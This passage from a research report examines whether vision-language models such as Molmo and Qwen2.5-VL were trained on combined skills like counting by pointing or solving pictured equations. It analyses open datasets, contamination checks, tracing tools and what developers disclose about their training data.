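| LLaVA 1.6-Mistral-7B | 63.67 | 92.18 | 58.69 | 64.43 | 54.68 |
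| Llama 3.2 11B | 26.74 | 91.82 | 24.55 | 29.48 | 60.00 |

The product predicts cascaded accuracy well. Four models scored three to six points higher than predicted, probably because a list that misses one object and repeats another still gives the right count.

Molmo-7B's direct accuracy is more than three times the product of its accuracies on the two steps, so it can't come from combining those steps as tested. Even if the model counted its lists perfectly, it would reach only about 47%, still below its direct accuracy. When asked directly, it must either find objects better than it does in the detection test or reach a number without listing them.

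Molmo-7B scored a strangely low 38% when counting a correct list. A mismatch in coordinates doesn't seem to explain this. The researchers wrote the lists in pixel coordinates, whereas Molmo was trained on a scale from 0 to 100, but it apparently did no better in the cascaded test, where it counted its own points. A loss of general ability with text may have contributed. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024), the developers' own account, reports that one 7B version scored 58.8% on GSM8K in text form, compared with 71.8% for the language model it was built from. Its image training had included no text-only data.

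The larger model, Molmo-72B, has no composition gap on COCO-Count because its cascaded score is below its direct score. But with a single prompt to detect the objects and then count them, it scored 67.51%, ten points above direct inference. This shows that it was combining its skills badly in direct inference. The cascaded test did not reveal this because the model made so many errors when counting the list in the second call.

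### Counting by pointing

Ontalvilla and colleagues suggest that Molmo does comparatively well under direct inference because its developers may have trained it on this task. Molmo's public training data supports this explanation. For the PixMo-Points dataset, annotators chose something in an image, described it and pointed to every instance of it, which produced 2.3 million pairs of questions and points from 223,000 images. For PixMo-Count, the developers ran an object detector on web images and used its output to make 36,000 training images, each with points, a counting question and an answer between 0 and 10.

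Given a photograph of three cups, Molmo learned to write the position of each cup in turn, then the total. It numbers the points from top to bottom and left to right, so the last number is the answer. Some of the roughly 100 question templates asked only where things were, and others asked how many. The two datasets supplied 35% of the fine-tuning examples because the developers raised the share of pointing data after finding that models learned pointing more slowly than question answering. By the definitions used so far, Molmo was trained on the same type of task and practised both skills together in one answer.

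Deitke and colleagues measured how much pointing helps, using trial models trained only on these two datasets. On validation images from PixMo-Count, a model that pointed and then counted scored 86.3%, one that gave only a count scored 80.2%, and one that gave the count before the points scored 77.6%. A model that wrote the right number of points in random places scored 76.3%, so the extra text alone did not help. Pointing first added about six percentage points, but a model could do well on these images just by training on counting questions.

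The training data explains Molmo's scores on PixMo-Count well, but it explains those on COCO-Count less convincingly, since Llama 3.2 11B did slightly better there than either Molmo model under direct inference. Like Molmo-7B, Llama also scored higher directly (60.00%) than in two calls (29.48%), although Ontalvilla and colleagues say its developers did not train it for detection and counting. If they are right, a model can show this pattern without any training in counting by pointing. If Llama did train on ordinary "how many" questions, those would explain its direct score, and similar questions in Molmo's data could explain Molmo's.

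Molmo's lead over Llama also depends heavily on the test. On PixMo-Count's test images, Deitke and colleagues report 84.8% for one 7B version of Molmo and 47.4% for Llama, a lead of 37 points. On CountBenchQA, an older set of counting questions, the scores were 88.5% and 73.1%, a lead of 15 points. On COCO-Count, the lead disappears. Two teams ran the tests, so differences in prompting may account for some of this variation. But Molmo's lead is largest on images that its developers collected in the same way as its training images, as we would expect if much of what it learned was specific to images of that kind.

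### The same data in Qwen2.5-VL

A composition gap is poor evidence that a combination was missing from training, because a model can still have a gap after training on the combination. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) lists PixMo's public pointing and counting data among the sources used to teach the model to point. Both Qwen models still did better in two calls, by 4.58 points for the 7B model and 3.46 for the 72B model, averaged over the two sets.

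One could reply that Qwen2.5-VL had too little of the data or learned it in a format that the test did not call for. The report gives no quantity for the PixMo data, so outsiders can't check the amount, but there is some evidence about the format. Qwen2.5-VL learned to give positions in pixels and in several layouts, and its developers got their best counting result, 93.6% on the CountBench benchmark, with a "detect then count" style prompt. Perhaps the model can count by locating objects but seldom does so when someone simply asks how many there are.

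Results from Ontalvilla and colleagues' own prompt of this kind partly support the idea. The prompt raised the 72B model's accuracy by 2.41 points on CV-Bench and 3.19 on COCO-Count. It raised the 7B model's accuracy by 2.03 points on CV-Bench but did not improve it on COCO-Count. The researchers also read 66 CV-Bench answers that the 7B model got right only with the prompt. Under direct inference, the model had described the picture region by region, whereas the prompt made it look for the objects it was asked about.

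The printed example shows a different fault, however. When asked how many bottles were in a picture, the model found one decanter, concluded that only one object could be a bottle, and then chose option D, which stood for two. It had counted correctly but picked the wrong letter. If many of the other answers failed in this way, part of the gap on CV-Bench is unrelated to finding or counting objects. COCO-Count answers are numbers, not letters, so this fault can't explain the gap there.

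Molmo is also sensitive to the form of a question. Its developers found that training on "how many" questions without points could stop it from pointing when asked to count, so they added an instruction such as "Answer without points" to those questions. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) took models trained to point and tested them on pictures altered to contradict what models tend to memorize. The models often failed to point unless the prompt contained certain patterns, even when pointing would have improved the answer.

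### Testing whether format matters

A defender of the training-data explanation could excuse almost any result by saying that the data was too scarce or in the wrong format. This reply is useful only when someone varies the amount or the format and holds everything else fixed. Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026) varied the format in *Getting to the Point*. They fine-tuned four models on the same pictures and questions, once with only the count as the answer and once with the position of each object followed by the count.

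The training pictures contained one to nine simple shapes. The test pictures contained 10 to 18, in combinations of color and shape that were absent from the fine-tuning data. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the last column, a program counted the points the model listed and ignored its stated total.

| Model | Direct, before fine-tuning | Trained on counts | Trained on points and counts | Program counts the points |
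|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 20.67 | 30.86 | 19.44 | 80.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.41 | 32.00 | 46.19 | 94.96 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 19.19 | 30.20 | 72.22 | 92.18 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 46.76 | 45.52 | 97.33 | 97.94 |

The training format clearly affects how well a model counts. With up to nine shapes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 93.02% after training on counts alone and 99.88% after training with points. With more shapes the gap widened, and the version trained on counts alone was right less than a third of the time. It had learned to count only within the range it practised, while the version trained with points had learned to locate objects in pictures with twice as many.

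The same model's stated total matched the number of points it had just written only 48.79% of the time, although Qwen2.5-VL-7B had given the right total for 99.53% of the correct lists in COCO-Count. Those lists gave each object its own labelled entry and were probably shorter. A high score on one kind of list evidently does not establish the general list-counting skill that the product calculation assumes.

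Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on these pictures fell from 23.41% to 14.04% when it was asked to point before counting, even though it had been trained on PixMo data. After fine-tuning, models did use their points. When Alghisi and colleagues replaced pictures of up to nine shapes with a black image and supplied the correct points, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points, but it collapsed when they removed a point from the list. The models were taking the total from the text, as the split into two skills assumes.

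The benefit was smaller on photographs of 11 to 20 objects, after training on photographs of up to 10. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 8.82% when trained on counts and 25.68% when trained with points. Counting its points with a program raised the score to 33.53%. Finding the objects was probably the main difficulty, since real objects overlap and hide one another.

Ontalvilla and colleagues' fine-tuning of Llama also shows how narrow such training can be. Training on COCO-Count raised the model's direct accuracy on that set from 60.00% to 69.09%, but lowered its accuracy on CV-Bench from 61.55% to 46.44%. Both sets require counting objects in photographs, but COCO-Count asks for a number and CV-Bench asks for a letter, which may be enough to explain the loss. A search of the fine-tuning data would find thousands of counting examples, and anyone who relied on them to predict the change on CV-Bench would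 expect accuracy to rise.

### Counting in newer models

In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models count better when they mark objects as they go. Their program let a model place numbered dots on a picture, look at the result and correct it. On 90 PixMo-Count photographs with two to ten objects, this clearly helped only one of nine models, Qwen3-VL-32B, which rose from 65.6% to 78.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.2% directly and 90.0% with dots. On pictures of black dots and other simple shapes, GPT-5 mini, which placed its numbered dots least precisely, fell from 48% to 18%.

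The team also secretly removed or added a dot before returning the picture to the model. If a model takes its total from the dots, the total should change, and it did for models that pointed precisely. This test works on closed models because it doesn't require access to their training data, but it only shows how a model reached an answer, not where it learned to do so. Anyone can download PixMo-Count's training images, and Gemini's high direct score could come from those images, from other counting data, or from combining skills it learned separately.

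## What open instruction and document datasets contain

PixMo-Count is one of the seven PixMo datasets released by Molmo's developers. Two others, PixMo-AskModelAnything and PixMo-Docs, contain questions about text in pictures. Ontalvilla and colleagues cite PixMo-AskModelAnything to explain Molmo's small composition gap on exam questions. Anyone can download these datasets, along with much larger ones from other teams, and search them for examples that train a model to combine reading and reasoning.

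### How Molmo's developers made their questions

For PixMo-AskModelAnything, Deitke and colleagues had annotators choose an image and type a question about it. An OCR program transcribed any text in the image, and a model trained on PixMo's captions described the scene. A language model that never received the image then wrote an answer from the transcript and description. The annotator accepted the answer or explained what was wrong and asked for another. This produced 162,000 question-answer pairs on 73,000 images.

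The procedure resembles cascaded inference, with one program for reading and another for reasoning. Molmo then trained on the image, the question and the answer, without the transcript. Questions that needed both reading and reasoning therefore trained Molmo directly on the combination, using answers from the cascade.

In one randomly selected example, an annotator asks for the letters of "East Rabbit" in alphabetical order, and the answer is AABBEEIRRSTT. Those are the letters of "Easter Rabbit", which is presumably the wording in the picture, so Molmo had to read the phrase and then sort its letters. Another question is how many times the digit 1 appears in a photo of contact details, which takes reading and counting. Most of the other examples that Deitke and colleagues print are questions about what kind of car or doughnut is in the picture, which take neither reading nor counting.

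All the images in PixMo-Docs were drawn by programs that a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote. They show charts, tables, diagrams and other documents. To vary them, the developers gave Claude topics and invented characters. For example, "restaurant menu" combined with a Tennessee barbecue enthusiast produced a Southern fusion menu. A second language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote questions and answers from the program code without seeing the images. The set has 255,000 images and 2.3 million question-answer pairs, about half of them on charts. If a question asks for the difference between two bars, GPT-4o mini can take both values from the code, but Molmo has to read them from the chart before it subtracts.

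A smaller set, PixMo-CapQA, has 214,000 pairs that a language model wrote from captions alone. One is a mathematics problem about the area of a youth soccer field. The field is 1.5 times as long as it is wide, and its perimeter in metres is 20 times the number of players in the picture. In the answer, there are nine players, so the perimeter is 180 metres and the area is 1,944 square metres. This pair trains counting combined with algebra, but not reading text in an image combined with algebra, because the problem is typed.

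PixMo-AskModelAnything supplied 3.8% of Molmo's fine-tuning examples and PixMo-Docs supplied 14.4%. The 7B version based on Qwen2 trained for 30,000 steps on 256 examples per step, so it trained on each image in either set about four times on average. PixMo-Docs was therefore a much larger source of practice in reading and reasoning than the mathematics problems in PixMo-AskModelAnything, and an explanation of Molmo's small gap that mentions only those problems is incomplete.

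### Transcribing, finding and calculating

Other teams have built larger collections, mostly by converting existing datasets into a common format. The Cauldron, which Laurençon and colleagues built for their model Idefics2, combines 50 datasets that include charts, scanned forms, geometry problems and diagrams. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) reports that The Cauldron has 2.0 million images and 27.8 million question-answer pairs. Docmatix, from some of the same researchers as The Cauldron, has 9.5 million pairs on 2.4 million document images. The researchers removed about 15% of the generated pairs because the answers were made up or the questions had no answer in the document.

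FineVision was the largest open collection of its kind when it appeared in October 2025. It draws on more than 200 sources and has 17.3 million images and 88.9 million turns. It separates plain transcription ("Naive OCR") from questions that require reading ("OCR QA"). Adding up the subsets gives about 3.5 million samples of transcription, 2.4 million of questions about text, 2.2 million on charts and tables, and 550,000 of mathematics with pictures.

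The category labels are only a rough guide. One subset labeled "Naive OCR" comes from a project on asking questions about handwritten documents and has about four turns per image, which suggests question answering rather than transcription. One subset labeled "OCR QA", judging by its name, is for converting diagrams into text. Average answer length helps show which skill a subset trains.

| Subset of FineVision | Images | Tokens per answer | Apparent task |
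|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX formulas | 552,340 | 78 | Transcribe a formula |
| CoSyn-400k mathematics | 66,714 | 429 | Solve a problem, with working |
| Geometry3K | 2,091 | 1 | Choose the answer to a geometry problem |
| GeomVerse | 9,303 | 263 | Solve a geometry problem, with working |
| DocVQA | 10,189 | 7 | Find text in a document and copy it |
| TAT-DQA | 2,448 | 89 | Find figures in financial reports and calculate |
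| ChartQA | 18,265 | 5 | Read or compare values in a chart |
| Diagram image-to-text | 300 | 69 | Describe a diagram |
| AI2D | 4,858 | 107 | Answer questions about science diagrams |

If the equation from the start of the report, 3x + 7 = 22, appeared as an image in the formula subset, the correct answer would be its LaTeX code. In the CoSyn subset, the answer would probably be a worked solution ending in x = 5. Solving an equation from an image would therefore be a new combination for a model trained only on the formula subset and on algebra as text, but not for a model trained on all of FineVision.

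Many questions about forms and other documents require neither full transcription nor reasoning, so these datasets need a finer distinction. Deitke and colleagues note that DocVQA requires answers copied verbatim from the document. A model trained on it may learn to find the total on an invoice without adding up the items. Only calculated answers train reading together with arithmetic, and other document sets in FineVision record whether an answer was extracted or calculated, along with the steps of the calculation.

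Even a single dataset can train different things, depending on how developers prepare it. Molmo's developers marked parts of each science diagram in AI2D with letters. When a question asks for a part, such as an organ or a stage in a life cycle, the model answers with its letter. It has to understand the diagram and know some science, but it doesn't write out its reasoning. FineVision's developers converted multiple-choice questions so that the answer includes an explanation, and the average answer in their version of AI2D is 107 tokens long.

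Older academic datasets contain many very short answers, which may be one reason models answer briefly when given a picture. Sun and colleagues found this brevity in Qwen3-VL-8B, but outsiders cannot check whether such data caused it. Molmo's developers put a tag such as "vqa2:" before questions from academic datasets so that the model would give very short answers only when the tag was present.

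### Contamination in the large collections

Wiedmann and colleagues looked for test items by comparing every training image with the images in 66 public benchmarks. They used a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers and is good at recognising copies, and they flagged training images with a similarity of at least 0.95 to a benchmark image. They then removed the flagged images, trained the same small model again and measured how much its average score on 11 benchmarks fell.

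| Collection | Images | Flagged | Fall in score after removal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Cauldron | 2.0 million | 3.05% | 2.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5 million | 2.15% | 2.7 |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4 million | 2.29% | 3.7 |
| FineVision | 17.3 million | 1.02% | 1.6 |

FineVision has the lowest rate, but 1.02% of its 17.3 million images is about 176,000, nearly three times as many as in The Cauldron. Its developers left the flagged images in the release, so anyone who trains on the standard download trains on them too.

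The fall in score is an imperfect measure of memorised answers. The similarity check wrongly flags charts that share a template but have different numbers, so removing them takes out legitimate training examples. It also misses some copies, for example among hand drawings. Because it compares only images, it can't match typed benchmark questions that were later rendered as pictures to the same questions in FineVision's text-only subsets.

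### How to search a dataset for a combination

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether Molmo was trained on mathematics problems shown as pictures. A thorough search has six steps, starting with the easiest.

1. List the datasets from every stage of training, with their proportions. Names help with sets such as DocVQA, but the name AskModelAnything gives no hint that the set contains mathematics.
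2. Read the question templates and the rules for converting each dataset. If a script produced the questions, a few templates show what thousands of examples train. The rules also show the form of the answer, which the name AI2D does not.
3. Search the text of the questions and answers for equations and for words such as "solve". The answers matter most, because an annotator may type only "what is the answer?" and leave the problem in the picture.
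4. Run an OCR program over the images and search the transcripts. If a picture contains a problem and the answer contains a calculation, the pair is a likely example of the combination. Faulty transcription will hide some of these, especially handwritten formulas.
5. Compare the training images with the test images. This finds copies, and its false alarms are useful too: a chart with the same template and different numbers is a poor sign of contamination but a good sign of practice on the same type of task.
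6. Read examples by hand, starting with those that the searches found and then taking a random sample of the rest.

The random sample shows how much the searches could have missed. Imagine that an auditor reads 300 random pairs from PixMo-AskModelAnything and finds no pictured mathematics. If a fraction p of all pairs were of this kind, the probability of finding none would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

The probability (1 − p)^300 equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.0099. At 95% confidence, up to about 1% of the set, or about 1,600 of the 162,000 pairs, could still be mathematics problems in images. Molmo's training used each image about four times, so it could have included such problems more than 6,000 times.

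If a sample contains no hits, the upper limit on the share of matching pairs is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. This limit falls slowly as more pairs are read, and 3,000 pairs with no hit still allow about 160 examples in the full set. Ruling out a single example with the same confidence would require reading 95% of the set, or 153,900 pairs. Sampling is better for estimating how common something is. Three hits in 300 would put the share between about 0.2% and 2.9%, or between 300 and 4,700 pairs. Ontalvilla and colleagues do not give a rough count, but a sample of this size would have supplied one.

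### What tracing tools add

An audit searches the data for a given task, whereas tracing tools start from a model's answer and look for the training examples behind it. The best-known tracing tool, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), was built for text. It takes an answer from one of the open OLMo language models and finds passages that also occur word for word in the training data. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about four and a half seconds because its developers sorted the data in advance, so any phrase can be looked up like a word in a dictionary.

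When an OLMo model solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, the tool found one step of the solution in the fine-tuning data, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The model had therefore been trained on that step, but the match does not show that it had been trained on the problem, or that it would have failed without the matching document. The tool's developers warn against treating a match as a cause.

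Word-for-word matching also misses near-copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on program code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because each new name broke the match. Changing the numbers in a mathematics problem would probably have a similar effect.

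Ai2 (2025), which develops both Molmo and OLMo, says the tool finds documents with matching text. The same method could search Molmo's questions and answers, but not the text inside its pictures.

Influence estimates try to measure cause directly. They approximate how a model's error on one test item would change if a given training example counted slightly more. In the usual form, the estimate is

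I = −g\*ᵀ C⁻¹ gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the training example (the direction in which the model's error on it rises fastest), g\* is the gradient of the test item, and C corrects for the way parameters interact. A negative value means that more weight on the example would reduce the error on the test item.

This has now been done for models that take images. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models of about two billion parameters, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on captions, chest X-rays and questions about photographs, then estimated influence in them. Their method, MOSAIC, also shows which words and parts of the training image carry the influence. For a photo of a medicine bottle, it picked out training examples with cough medicine and similar containers.

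The method would work well for the question of equations in pictures. If the most influential examples were transcriptions of formulas, the model would probably be combining skills, and if they were solved equations in pictures, it would be repeating a trained task. But MOSAIC covers only the fine-tuning examples, so it could not trace algebra that a model had learned from text before fine-tuning. The two-billion-parameter models were also close to the largest that the team's single GPU could handle.

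There is still little evidence that MOSAIC finds the right training examples. Its developers ranked a model's internal features by influence and switched off the top 256. In one test, this changed 38.3% of the answers, compared with 8.3% when they ranked features by how strongly they were active. This shows that the features affect the answer, but it is little evidence of which examples created them. The choice of C can also completely change the ranking of examples. With one candidate for C that the team rejected, the ten most influential examples after 10 steps of the calculation were all different from the ten after 160 steps.

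A stronger check needs cases in which the source is known. *TRAK* (2023) describes one for text: researchers fine-tune a language model on short abstracts, pick facts that it gets right only after fine-tuning, and test whether a method can find the abstracts that state them. A similar test for images could add a known set of pictured equations to the training data. Choosing examples because they look like the test picture is a poor substitute. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that, for models that generate images, standard measures of image similarity are poor at identifying influential training images.

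The most direct evidence comes from removing data and retraining, which open data makes possible. Deitke and colleagues removed whole datasets. Without PixMo-Docs, Molmo's average on 11 benchmarks fell from 76.9 to 75.8. Without PixMo-AskModelAnything, it fell only to 76.8, although people liked the resulting model's answers less. None of the 11 benchmarks measures the composition gap, so these results don't show whether PixMo-AskModelAnything made Molmo's gap small. Measuring the gap in the retrained models would test this.

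### What open data leaves hidden

Molmo's developers published the image data they trained on, but they started from existing models. The 72B model and one of the 7B models use Qwen2 as their language model, and all the released versions described by Deitke and colleagues use OpenAI's CLIP as their image encoder. Anyone can download Qwen2 and CLIP, but their developers have not published the training data. The other 7B model uses OLMo, whose training data are public, so only its image encoder's data are unpublished.

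Qwen2 takes only text, so Molmo could have learned algebra, or even the answers to particular exam questions, from Qwen2's hidden training data, but that data could not have contained a question in a picture. CLIP learned by matching pictures with captions. Its data may well include photographs of worksheets, perhaps with solutions in the captions, but CLIP never learned to write an answer. Any training in writing answers to pictured mathematics problems must therefore have come from Molmo's published data. Searching that data comes close to settling whether Molmo trained on the combination, though the origin of each separate skill stays partly unknown.

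A fully open version of Molmo was possible with little effect on performance. In a trial, Molmo scored 77.2 with MetaCLIP, an encoder with public training data, and 76.9 with OpenAI's CLIP. The developers write that they should have used MetaCLIP as the default, but they tested it too late to retrain everything. The next generation still relies partly on closed data. According to The Letter Two (2025), a technology news site, the 4B and 8B versions of Molmo 2 are built on Qwen 3, and a separate 7B version uses Olmo. Ai2 says that researchers can inspect every component of the 7B version, including the vision encoder. This access is useful, but it does not by itself let researchers search the images the encoder was trained on.

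Some open datasets include synthetic data from closed models, whose own training data outsiders cannot see. Closed language models wrote the programs and questions in PixMo-Docs, and several FineVision subsets include captions or answers from GPT-4V, a closed model that can process images. Outsiders can read all of these examples and tell whether they require reading and reasoning together. But if GPT-4V had memorised a benchmark question, it could have reworded the question in its output, and neither a text search nor an image comparison would be likely to find it.

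Deitke and colleagues used no outside vision-language model to make PixMo, because they wanted to show how to build a strong one from scratch without copying the abilities of a closed one. They did use closed language models, arguing that an open language model could do the same job once it is good enough, whereas using one vision-language model to build another is circular. Their argument is about whether others can rebuild the dataset. A closed language model could still have copied test questions into the training data, and that risk is greatest for exam questions, which circulate widely as text.

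## What public reports let an outsider establish: Qwen2.5-VL and closed models

Anyone can search the images used to train Molmo, but Alibaba has not released the training data for Qwen2.5-VL. It has released the model's parameters and, in February 2025, a technical report. Outsiders have to infer what the model was trained on from the report's wording, as Ontalvilla and colleagues did when they explained the model's small composition gaps on exam questions. Their explanation holds only if the developers trained the model to solve problems shown as images, so it matters how far the report supports that.

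### Sorting the claims in the Qwen2.5-VL report

Technical reports contain both data claims, which describe what went into training (such as six million tables), and ability claims, which describe what the finished model can do (such as extracting figures from a table). The two are easy to confuse, so the table separates them for the Qwen Team's statements relevant to problems shown as images.

| Statement | Kind of claim | What the model probably practised |
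|---|---|---|
| Synthesised documents with tables, charts and equations | Data | Transcribing a page into HTML |
| 1 million synthetic charts | Data | Reading charts, with or without calculation |
| 6 million real tables | Data | Transcribing tables |
| "Multi-modal academic questions" | Data | Answering study questions that come with an image |
| "Multimodal mathematics" | Data | Solving mathematics problems that come with an image |
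| A fine-tuning subset for mathematical problem-solving | Data | Solving problems, with or without images |
| Step-by-step solutions, kept only if the answer was right | Data | Reasoning in steps, partly from images |
| Extracting data from invoices, forms and tables | Ability | Unknown |
| Parsing handwriting | Ability | Unknown |
| A score of 74.8 on MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark | Ability | Unknown |

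The synthesised documents are the easiest to classify because the developers published the answer format. Each element of a page becomes an HTML element with its content and coordinates. If a page contained 3x + 7 = 22, the correct output would be that equation and its position, not x = 5. The six million tables went through a table recognition program, so the model probably learned to reproduce them too. The report gives no such detail about the million charts, which the developers drew with ordinary plotting software. Such charts can train arithmetic as well as reading, as they did in PixMo-Docs, so their number doesn't show which skill they trained.

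The report describes the most relevant data in the least detail. It lists ten kinds of pretraining data and describes six under separate headings, but "multi-modal academic questions" is not one of the six. "Multimodal mathematics" appears once, in a list of what the second phase of pretraining added, and is missing from the table that summarises the same phase. That phase used 2 trillion tokens. If mathematics with images made up a thousandth of them and each problem took 1,000 tokens, the model would have trained on two million such problems. The report is equally consistent with twenty thousand or twenty million. It also doesn't specify whether the problems were in the images or typed beside diagrams.

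Fine-tuning used about 2 million examples, half of them text only. The developers name a subset for mathematical problem-solving but don't place it in either half. To make worked solutions, they had an intermediate version of the model attempt problems with known answers, in mathematics, programming and questions about images, and kept the attempts that reached the right answer. They also filtered the reasoning, because models sometimes ignore or misread the image partway through a solution. At least some of the solutions must therefore have reasoned from images.

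Qwen2.5-VL was very likely trained to solve problems that included images, and the text of the problem was probably sometimes inside the image, as on a scanned worksheet. But the report gives no examples of such problems and no count of them.

Alibaba could probably supply the number easily. To filter the fine-tuning data, the developers used a classifier that sorts question-answer pairs into eight domains and 30 subcategories. The report names four of the subcategories, all concerning program code. An outsider can't list all the datasets, which was the first step of the search described for Molmo. The data sections name only two public datasets: PixMo's pointing and counting data, and DataComp, a collection of captioned web images that helped train the image encoder.

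### Abilities read as training data

Ontalvilla and colleagues write that the Qwen2.5-VL report mentions invoices, forms, receipts, tables and diagrams as training data. The report's description of the data includes tables and diagrams, but not invoices, forms or receipts. Invoices and forms appear only in the abstract, in a sentence about what the model can do, which the researchers seem to have mistaken for a claim about training data.

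Inferring a model's training from its ability and then citing that training to explain the ability is circular. The mistake is understandable, because a model that handles invoices well has probably trained on some. But if every strong ability counted as evidence of its own training, no model could ever be shown to have combined skills for the first time. A claim about the training data that doesn't depend on the ability avoids this problem, and "multimodal mathematics" is one such claim. Ontalvilla and colleagues may well be right about Qwen2.5-VL, though there is better evidence for their view than the evidence they cited.

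The same confusion could arise over handwriting. The Qwen Team list handwriting, tables, charts, chemical formulas and music sheets among the things the model can parse. Their description of the training data mentions all of these except handwriting. If Qwen2.5-VL solves a pupil's handwritten homework, we can't tell from the report whether it was trained on handwritten exercises or combined handwriting recognition with mathematics it learned from typeset pages.

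The developers also attribute record scores on two document-reading benchmarks to "curated training data" and a capable language model, but they describe no experiment that varied either one. Their opinion deserves some weight because they know what went into the model, but it is much weaker evidence than the trials in which Molmo's developers removed whole datasets and trained again.

### When training counts as documented

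Ontalvilla and colleagues studied only models whose training stages and objectives are "publicly documented", including Llama 3.2. Deitke and colleagues, who built Molmo, put Llama 3 among the models whose data details are unpublished. Both descriptions are fair, because Meta published a long report on how it trained Llama 3 but not the data.

A report is good evidence that a model trained on each of two skills, because developers seldom report datasets they didn't use. It is almost no evidence that the model never trained on both together, because reports describe categories of data and that claim is about every example. Llama 3.2's documentation is therefore enough to show that the model has both skills, but falls far short of showing that combining them was new to it.

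After checking each model's papers and technical reports, Ontalvilla and colleagues conclude from the lack of any mention that LLaVA's and Llama's developers did not explicitly train these models for object detection. They may be right, but a missing mention is weak evidence that developers didn't train on something, especially if they considered the data routine. The Qwen report, for example, mentions multimodal mathematics only as two words in a list, and a slightly shorter list would have omitted it.

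### Later Qwen reports

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, published nine months later, answers more of the question. The developers describe a "divide-and-conquer" approach to science and mathematics, in which they built visual perception and reasoning in text separately, then integrated them. For perception, they used programs to draw geometric diagrams and made 1 million samples of pointing at features such as corners and intersections, 2 million questions about diagrams and 6 million captions. For reasoning in text, they reused data from the language model Qwen3. They then used the exercises and reasoning samples described earlier, more than 70 million in all, to train the model to use perception and reasoning together.

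Ideally, skill composition would have been measured on a model that had the separate skills but had not yet been trained on the exercises. In their account of the data, the developers don't mention testing such a model, or say whether the exercises were added later in training or mixed in from the start.

The Qwen3-VL Technical Report is more specific about documents. The Qwen team took multi-page PDFs and generated questions that require reasoning across pages, charts, tables and body text. If the model received those pages as images, as it did in the transcription data made from the same kind of document, each question trained reading and reasoning together. The team also used questions from the programming site Stack Overflow that include images. Qwen3-VL was therefore almost certainly trained on reading combined with reasoning, and probably on solving equations in pictures. The second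 is less certain only because it is a more narrowly defined skill.

One passage suggests that some of the ability came from text. The developers trained the smaller Qwen3-VL models on answers from stronger ones, using only text, and report significant improvements on multimodal tasks as well. The passage gives no figures, but the reported improvement fits the experiment by Lau and colleagues, in which training on typed problems raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on problems shown as images.

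The newest report, *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), gives less detail. Published in September by the same team, it describes a model that takes text, images, sound and video. The main pretraining stage used about 2.5 trillion tokens, of which 0.35 trillion were images, but the account of this stage does not describe what the images show. The developers started from the image encoder of Qwen3.5, an earlier model. According to *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open weights MoE performers*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Alibaba disclosed neither the encoder nor the training data of Qwen3.5. These documents therefore do not let an outsider trace what the earlier encoder was trained on.

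In the report's one revealing passage, the developers write that spoken questions remained harder for the model than the same kinds of question in text. This resembles the gap between pictured and typed exam questions. The developers used reinforcement learning to make the model's answers more consistent across types of input. If that training included pictured versions of typed questions, the model was trained directly on the combination at issue, but they list only broad types of task, so an outsider can't tell.

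Alibaba has since become less open. In November 2026 it announced Qwen4-Max, which reads text, images and video, in a blog post but did not release the weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The company did say that it had kept training material on finding and fixing software flaws and removed material aimed at improving attacks. Evidently a company can publish what it removed from training when it wants readers to know, even for a closed model.

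### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose

Developers of closed models usually publish a system card or model card, which covers the model's abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card, from June 2026, describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. This description would fit almost any large model of the past few years, whether or not it takes images.

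Filings under European law contain somewhat more detail. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the number of training images in the top size range, more than 1 billion. It describes them as photographs, web pages with text and images, computer graphics, and prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning. The company crawled "document sharing sites" and "math sites", among others, and lists the crawled content as text and images. It also bought or licensed images and used synthetic ones.

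A reader could reasonably conclude that Claude Opus 5 trained on some images of mathematics. Even if only one image in a million showed an exercise, there would be more than a thousand of them. But the filing does not say whether the model learned to respond to such images with a caption, a transcription or a solution. The strongest hint that it learned to write solutions is probably that the filing lists reinforcement learning prompts under images, because that stage rewards right answers. However, those prompts could equally well have been about photographs or screenshots.

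OpenAI and Google first published a similar level of detail. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a European think tank, calls the descriptions of training data in the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 model cards "very brief". Both companies have since filed summaries in Europe. Maynard's *EU AI Act Training Transparency* compares filings and finds that Google, Meta and OpenAI report image, audio and video data. An outsider can therefore learn that these companies trained on images, but users could already infer that from the models' abilities.

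The following table compares the four documents that describe image data in most detail.

| Model | Amount of image data | Description of the images | Evidence of solving problems from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Counts for charts and tables only | Ten kinds of data, six described | Two phrases and a filter for reasoning steps |
| Qwen3-VL | Counts for many kinds | Detailed, by subject and task | Over 60 million exercises, format unclear |
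| Qwen3.8-Omni | 0.35 trillion tokens | None for the main stage | Broad types of task only |
| Claude Opus 5 | More than 1 billion images | Four broad types | Mathematics sites in the crawl |

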